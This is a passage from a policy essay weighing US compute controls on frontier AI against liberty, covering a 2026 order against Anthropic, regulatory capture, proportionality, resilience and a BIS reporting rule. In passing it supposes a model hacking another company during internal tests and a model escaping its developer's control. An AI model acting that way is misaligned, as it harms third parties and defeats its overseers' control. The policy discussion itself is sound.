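Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. A government request is hard to refuse when the last company to refuse one lost its best products. Conner's later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), points out that the framework was still unpublished in October, so the public didn't know which models it covered or who had seen it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) had raised similar concerns in August.

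The Center for American Progress is a liberal group opposed to the administration, but others who don't share its politics are also critical. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That is a good argument against controlling access to models this way, but it doesn't count against controls on chips.

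Conner's worst case is that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under a secret framework nobody would find out.

#### What the episode proves about compute controls

Commerce officials did this without needing a compute threshold, using a general power over exports and their own judgement of one model. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have given them much less discretion, since a training run either exceeds it or doesn't, whoever runs the company. As the AI Futures Project concedes, assessments of risk are easier for a hostile government to abuse.

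Chip licences are more open to misuse, because BIS decides them case by case and has already sent chip companies the same kind of letter. An official who could disable chips through on-chip features would have even more leverage.

Courts offer some protection. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a judge in California found the Pentagon's separate decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to be unlawful retaliation. But a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon on excluding the company's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider. Judges often defer to the government on national security, the reason officials give for most compute controls.

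Most of the critics accept that the government should have some such power. Conner accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and that the executive may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure, and Amodei's plan would pair a power to block models with protections against political favouritism. The dispute is about how to limit the power, and the June order is a fair example of what happens without limits.

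### Capture

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Axios reported in December 2026 that he had also described Amodei's plan for frontier developers as regulatory capture.

The charge that controls favour large companies has a sound basis in costs. Suppose safety rules cost every covered developer $5 million a year. That is about 3.6% of the budget for a start-up that spends $140 million on its only large training run, but about 0.01% of a $40 billion annual computing bill for a large company. Large companies can also afford to help write the tests. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* warns that even the voluntary federal review could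 favour incumbents, partly because it relies on classified benchmarks. A new company may have no staff with clearance to see them.

Amodei answered in 2025 that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from its heaviest requirements. This is a good answer for start-ups, but the exemption protects them only while they stay small. It does less for a challenger just behind the leading developers, the kind of company an incumbent has most reason to fear.

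Supporters can also point out that Anthropic lost its two best models for 18 days under an administration that Sacks had served. This suggests that any attempt by the company to capture its regulator was going badly, though such an attempt could still succeed under a later president.

A company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't settle whether the rule is good. Fire codes may save lives even if a firm that makes fire doors lobbied for them. A more useful test is whether a rule burdens rivals in ways that its safety purpose doesn't require. A duty to secure the weights of the most capable models passes this test. The November 2026 chip rule does worse because it exempts American companies in Malaysia and the other four countries, and that exemption is better evidence of entrenchment than anything in Amodei's plan.

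States can also entrench their own power. Sastry and colleagues warn that people have used centralised power to suppress dissent and preserve inequality, and that compute is becoming a political resource as well as an economic one. The usual remedy is to divide that power, for example by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, but they note that each party can then block progress.

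Compute would still be concentrated without controls, because five companies already own most of the world's supply. Someone who fears concentrated power therefore has reason to want a check on those companies, but also to worry about who would provide it.

### Bostrom's argument that inaction also threatens liberty

All five claims depend on the assumption that people will stay freer if the state leaves computing alone. Nick Bostrom gives a reason to doubt this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

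The main example in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is "easy nukes". Building a nuclear bomb takes rare material and a large organisation, but nobody knew beforehand that it would be so hard. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, cities could not have survived for long, because among billions of people a few would want to destroy one.

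Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless societies become far better at policing individuals and at acting together across borders. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software scans the recordings for signs of forbidden work and alerts human officers. He acknowledges that a tyrant could use such a system, but argues that people who had seen a few cities destroyed might demand it anyway.

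By this argument, an AI model able to help any novice make a pathogen would be something like a black ball. If light controls on a few data centres could keep that model scarce until vaccines and screening were ready, those controls would protect liberty, because the alternative is a government that watches every home laboratory and computer.

### Testing both slippery slopes

Opponents and supporters of compute controls each make a slippery-slope argument that ends in mass surveillance, the first starting from a control on data centres and the second from the absence of one. Such an argument works only if some mechanism makes each step more likely after the one before, and if mass surveillance is less likely when nobody takes the first step. People tend to apply these tests to the argument they dislike but not to their own.

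The gaming-chip arithmetic explains how controls could start a slippery slope, since officials will be tempted to lower a limit once it stops working. There are precedents for expansion. BIS extended its chip rules in 2023 and again in November 2026, each time to close a gap. Outside AI, a section of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let investigators demand records relevant to terrorism cases, and by 2013 the government was using it to collect the phone records of millions of people.

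The US government has also loosened or given up such powers. In 1999 Apple's new Power Mac G4 was fast enough to fall under American export rules for supercomputers. The government responded by raising the limit, and it raised it several more times by 2002. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. President Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months, and his diffusion rule never took effect. The record doesn't support the James Madison Institute's claim that a regulatory choke point will "inevitably" become a tool of political power. It does show that this sometimes happens, since the June order came within two weeks of a promise that there would be no licensing.

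The Power Mac example is only partly reassuring. Officials could raise the supercomputer limit as everyone's computers improved because it was meant to preserve a military lead. But raising a limit meant to keep a pathogen-designing model out of reach would mean abandoning that goal.

Going without controls could also extend state power, because a disaster could frighten legislatures into granting it. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which is good evidence that frightened legislatures hand over power quickly. However, most democracies later dropped the tracking apps and limits on movement they introduced during Covid-19, even though the disease killed millions of people.

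The earlier steps of Bostrom's slope are less certain. Nobody has shown that AI will make mass killing easy for a novice, and a disaster might come from a technology that chip rules don't cover. Even if the danger is real, compute controls might not prevent it, because the arithmetic behind the first slope applies here too. If a gaming computer can eventually train a model with a dangerous ability, controls on data centres will only have delayed anyone's access to it.

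Both slopes therefore depend on how fast the cost of training falls. If it stops falling, officials have little reason to extend a control to home computers, and a control on large data centres can keep a dangerous ability scarce for a long time. If it keeps falling at anything like the present rate, the control will either expand or lapse, and its value depends on what people do before then.

Neither slope's probability can be measured, but comparing them is still the right approach. Suppose a reporting rule raised the chance of creeping surveillance by one percentage point and lowered the chance of surveillance after a disaster by two. Someone who cared only about liberty should support the rule, and should oppose it if the numbers were reversed. A rule that covers only a few large developers and has an expiry date adds little to the risk of creeping surveillance. A permanent register of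 everyone's chips adds much more, so it would have to lower the chance of disaster considerably to make up for it.

A government could let its limit lapse when gaming computers reached it if it had spent the previous six years improving vaccines and the screening of DNA orders. If it had only enforced the limit, it would have to choose between giving up and monitoring everyone's computer.

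## Comparing compute controls with lighter rules, and limiting their powers

A control that could end in the monitoring of home computers needs a better defence than that it might help. Courts in Germany, Canada, South Africa, India and the European Union have a standard way of demanding one, called the proportionality test. When a law limits a right, the government has to satisfy four conditions:

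1. **Aim:** the law pursues a legitimate aim.
2. **Fit:** it actually helps to achieve that aim.
3. **Necessity:** no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim as well.
4. **Balance:** the benefit is worth the burden.

The best-known Canadian case, *R v Oakes* (1986), depended on how well a law fit its purpose. Police found David Oakes with eight small vials of hashish oil, and a statute presumed that anyone caught with drugs meant to sell them. The Supreme Court accepted the aim of fighting the drug trade but struck down the presumption, because having a small amount is weak evidence of dealing. A compute threshold is open to the same objection if training compute is weak evidence of danger. But a developer above the threshold usually has to file a report, which is much less serious than a trafficking conviction, so the threshold doesn't have to fit its purpose as closely.

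Courts have also dealt with risks that nobody can quantify. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, fearing it would breed resistant bacteria in people. Pfizer, which made it, sued because the science was unsettled. An EU court upheld the ban in 2002, ruling that a government need not wait for proof of harm but can't act on a purely hypothetical risk. Under that standard, the AI incidents of 2026 would probably justify a reporting duty, but less clearly a ban on training.

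A heavier rule fails the necessity condition only if a lighter one would work as well. If the lighter rule would prevent only half as much harm, the heavier rule still meets the condition, and the choice depends on whether the extra harm it prevents justifies the extra burden it imposes. Several lighter rules may also match the heavier one when combined, even if none does alone.

### What lighter rules can and cannot prevent

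Rules on particular uses apply to whoever uses AI for lending, hiring or medicine. They are a good way to address discrimination, but they don't cover a model that hacks another company during its developer's internal tests. A hospital that buys a model can't detect a fault that arose in training.

Rules on how AI is used aren't always lighter than compute controls, either. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes HB 1709, a Texas bill considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill could have affected most large employers in Texas, while a threshold of 10^26 FLOP affects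 a handful of companies.

Liability lets developers build what they like but makes them pay for the damage. But nobody can pay for a catastrophe, and compulsory insurance barely helps. The usual model for such insurance is nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners must buy insurance and pay into a common pool after an accident. The insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion, less than 0.2% of the cost of the $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example.

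Compulsory insurance would do more to reduce medium-sized harms from small companies. A start-up with $20 million in assets has little reason to worry that its model might cause a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage. An insurer with $1 billion at stake would want to inspect the start-up's security before setting a premium. A developer worth $500 billion could cover that damage itself, so insurance would change its behaviour much less.

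Victims would still have to prove what caused the harm. SB 53 gives them little help because it imposes no "downstream liability" on developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. Compute records might help. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests courts could treat training compute as an indicator of whether a developer should have foreseen the harm.

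Transparency duties place little burden on developers and produce evidence for stricter rules if they are needed. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In the text of SB 53 on ETO AGORA, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company might not have to report that a spy stole its best model until someone was hurt.

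A developer can also comply with a transparency law by publishing a bad plan. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, says that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Publicity may embarrass a company that does this, but it won't stop the company if it can tolerate the bad press.

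### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into society's defences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they group the measures into four kinds:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building knowledge and expertise, partly through transparency duties
- setting up specific defences, such as early-warning systems
- making AI widely available, including through open models

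They expect all of these to help no matter what happens with AI, except wide availability, which they concede could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives a precedent from computer security. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Governments didn't restrict these programs, and software companies used them to find and fix their own flaws. For biology, the essay recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defences work no matter who trained the model or how many FLOP it took, while a cap on training compute gives no protection once somebody finds a method that stays under it.

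Resilience also has gaps. Screening DNA orders won't help if a model escapes control inside its developer's systems. Many defences don't exist yet. Hospitals, schools and small government agencies are badly protected, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is poor at the patient, coordinated work needed to protect them.

This makes the necessity condition harder to apply. A government could compare a compute control with its existing defences or with those it could build. Only existing defences can stop an attack next year, but a government shouldn't be able to justify restrictions by failing to build better ones. The fairest answer is to allow the restriction for about as long as those defences would take to build.

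The essay also proposes a standard close to proportionality, under which a measure needs more justification the more it restricts conduct before any harm occurs, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did all three. A reporting duty passed by a legislature also applies before any harm occurs and burdens developers rather than criminals, but it restricts them very little and follows normal lawmaking.

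### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would leave FLOP out of the definition. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on developing general-purpose AI last year or plans to spend that much this year. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

A spending test avoids many arguments about what counts as training compute, such as whether to include compute used to generate training data with another model, to run training that failed and had to be restarted, or to keep a model learning from its users after release. The EU's total includes the compute used to make synthetic data, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, while California's definition doesn't mention it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles to make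 such totals harder to manipulate without discouraging safety work. For example, if safety training counted towards the total, a developer just below the threshold would have a reason to do less of it.

Company rules can also address dangers that don't come from any one model. A developer might guard an efficient training method badly, hire a saboteur, or run hundreds of small models together, none of them above a threshold. Since Kaplan's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models, theft of a training method looks like an especially serious risk. Regular company reports would also avoid the need to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. Anthropic already publishes figures of this kind, on how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute.

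A company could try to stay below the test's $1 billion threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. But banking and labour law have ways of treating linked companies as one, and with so few developers at the frontier, the split would be obvious. The test might also miss an efficient newcomer, which is a more serious problem. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. Unless salaries and planned spending had taken its total past $1 billion, the test would have left out a company that was already among the leaders.

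Dangerous abilities may also spread to many companies far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those risks. In that case, they suspect that strict rules on owning powerful models would seriously threaten personal liberty, and they would favour investing heavily in resilience.

An article in Lawfare reports that the federal executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, to write the rules for AI companies. Every frontier developer would have to obey these rules, but could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Industry staff know more about AI than officials do, which would help with Shavell's worry that regulators know too little. They also have more reason to write weak rules, so much would depend on how well the supervisor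 checks them.

### Limits on the regulator

If a government does choose a compute control, legal limits on its use can reduce the cost in liberty a good deal. Sastry and colleagues recommend five safeguards:

- Exclude small-scale computing and chips that aren't for AI.
- Protect privacy, for instance by checking the identity only of customers who directly buy very large amounts of cloud computing.
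- Reserve compute controls for harms that warrant prevention.
- Review each control at least once a year, and loosen it if it has become too strict.
- Put legal limits on the regulator, and give people ways to challenge its decisions.

Excluding small-scale computing is the best protection against expansion of the controls, but only if the legislature writes the minimum size into the law. If an agency can lower the minimum by itself, it can extend the controls to gaming computers.

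Yearly review is frequent compared with what other laws require. The US government, for example, must review its list of dangerous pathogens and toxins every two years. But training methods change faster than pathogens, so a compute threshold could be out of date even if it is reviewed every year.

The legal limits could specify what information a regulator may demand and from whom, and which controls it may impose. Sastry and colleagues also list public comment on draft rules, protection for whistleblowers, independent inspectors inside the agency, public reports and judicial review. Judicial review matters most for a company that suspects officials of punishing it, because a judge can make those officials give reasons.

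#### Expiry dates

An expiry date is a stronger limit than a review, because officials can ignore a review's recommendations but need a new vote to keep a power past its expiry date. The PATRIOT Act provision that the government used to collect phone records was due to expire in June 2015. The deadline forced Congress to act, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

Governments can get around expiry dates. The Export Administration Act, then the main American law on exports of civilian technology with military uses, lapsed in 2001. Presidents kept its rules in force under emergency powers until Congress replaced it in 2018. A compute law with an expiry date should therefore bar officials from continuing its controls under other powers.

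#### Checks that reveal only a yes or no

Nuclear inspectors sometimes need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works. Researchers have designed "information barriers" for this, in which instruments measure the sealed object and the inspector sees only a green or red light. Sastry and colleagues hope for something similar in AI, where a regulator might learn only whether a computation had followed the rules.

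This would suit a cap on training, because the regulator needs to know only whether a developer exceeded it, but not a duty to report safety tests, because the regulator needs the details. Both sides would also have to trust the instrument, and as the work on chip features has shown, nobody has built one that would withstand a determined government.

#### Safeguards in existing laws

| Safeguard | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US export control law |
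|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for smaller users | Developers below 10^25 FLOP, unless the Commission designates their model | Developers below 10^26 FLOP; lighter duties below $500 million in revenue | Chips below set performance limits |
| Review | A provider can ask for a new assessment six months after designation | Yearly recommendations on the definitions | When BIS chooses |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests | BIS must protect licence information |
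| Courts | The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce fines | The Attorney General must sue to collect a penalty | The statute exempts most decisions from ordinary judicial review |
| Expiry | The Commission's power to change the threshold runs for five years, then renews unless Parliament or the member states object | None | None |

SB 53 handles secrecy well. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. The American export law has the weakest safeguards of the three, although governments have used it for the most intrusive controls. It exempts BIS from the usual duty to take public comments before acting, though BIS often invites them anyway. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but that is harder to win.

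### A worked example: reporting runs above 10^26 FLOP

In September 2024 BIS proposed a reporting requirement to carry out President Biden's AI order. The draft in the Federal Register (2024) would have covered any American company or individual planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations within six months. It would also have covered anyone acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on numerical precision.

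Developers would have notified BIS every quarter, then had 30 days to answer questions about their training plans, the security of their weights and their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order four months later, before BIS had finished the rule.

#### Aim

Preventing a catastrophe is a legitimate aim, but BIS mostly cited the needs of national defence. It was relying on the Defense Production Act, a law about military supply, so it wrote at length about whether defence contractors could get capable and reliable AI. It even mentioned finding out whether the government should stimulate the development of certain models.

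The difference matters because the aim determines which questions officials may ask. The draft listed four topics but said questions might not be limited to them. A statute that named catastrophic risk as its purpose and restricted officials to questions about it would give them less room to seek unrelated information.

#### Fit

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024. Advance notice from those companies would have let a regulator ask how they planned to protect the weights while there was still time to improve the protection, since a run of 10^26 FLOP can take months.

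But the rule would miss a great deal:

- Most of the 2026 Claude models were below the threshold, as are distilled models.
- Specialised models can be far smaller. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations to train. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models above that level.
- A model can become more capable when its users give it more compute per task, as AISI found, without any new training run.
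- A Chinese developer working in China would have no duty to report.
- The draft required companies to report test results but not to run any tests.

The cluster threshold would fill part of the gap, since a company with enough chips would have to notify BIS even if its models were small. But the duty applied to whoever acquired or possessed the cluster, and many developers rent their chips. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that compute thresholds might miss high-performing models, and this has since happened. Omaar's concern about open-source projects is weaker at this level, because a project with $140 million for a training run can also afford to report it.

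So the rule only partly fits its aim. It would still give the government information it lacks about some of the largest training runs, which is a close enough fit for a duty this light, though not for a ban.

#### Necessity

None of the lighter rules would give the government the same information at the same time. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a model, which is months after training starts, and lawsuits come even later. A voluntary agreement would work for companies that chose to sign it and kept to it.

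The quarterly schedule is harder to defend. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, called it too heavy a burden and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. With yearly reports, though, a company could plan, start and finish a 90-day training run before its next report was due. A better rule would require notice 30 days before each large run and a short statement once a year. The government would hear about every large run before it started, and a company with nothing planned would no longer have to say so every three months.

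#### Balance

BIS estimated that the companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or a little over eight weeks of one person's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, the reports would cost $1 million a year in total, or about $67,000 per company, which is around 0.05% of the cost of one training run at the threshold.

The government would need staff to read the reports, and the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the Chip Security Act suggests that ten people would cost a little over $2 million a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, a rule costing a little over $3 million a year would break even by preventing about one death every three years. If BIS had underestimated the companies' costs tenfold, the rule would have to prevent a little more than one death a year.

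The reports also restrict liberty only slightly, because they contain nothing about what people ask a model. They do describe how companies protect their weights, so a leak would help thieves. The Defense Production Act makes the reports confidential, but the President can release them after finding that secrecy would harm national defence. A new statute could narrow that exception and let a company ask a judge to block a release.

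#### The most useful change

One option is to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic has recommended this for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), which reports statements by co-founder Sam McCandlish. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. This makes it hard to dismiss the recommendation as an attempt to burden competitors. Even if the lower threshold brought the total to fifty companies at 333 hours each, together they would spend only about $3.3 million a year. But, as with AB 1, better training methods would soon make the new threshold too high.

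Adding a company test would help more. Any developer that spent over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI would report on its most capable models, whatever their training compute. The FLOP threshold would still apply to everyone else, so that it covered a newcomer that did one very large training run. The company test would cover Anthropic's 2026 models without anyone counting their operations, and it would still cover their successors if training came to need only a tenth of the compute. It would add few companies, since most developers that spend this much probably also train at least one model above the threshold or own a large cluster.

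IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended another cheap improvement, a voluntary channel for employees and outsiders to submit their own reports. A company can leave things out of its report, and its engineers are the people most likely to notice.

Even with these changes, a small company that distilled a dangerous ability from a larger model would not have to report anything. A regulator would have to test the company's model to find the ability, and the government would need defences in case nobody tested it in time.
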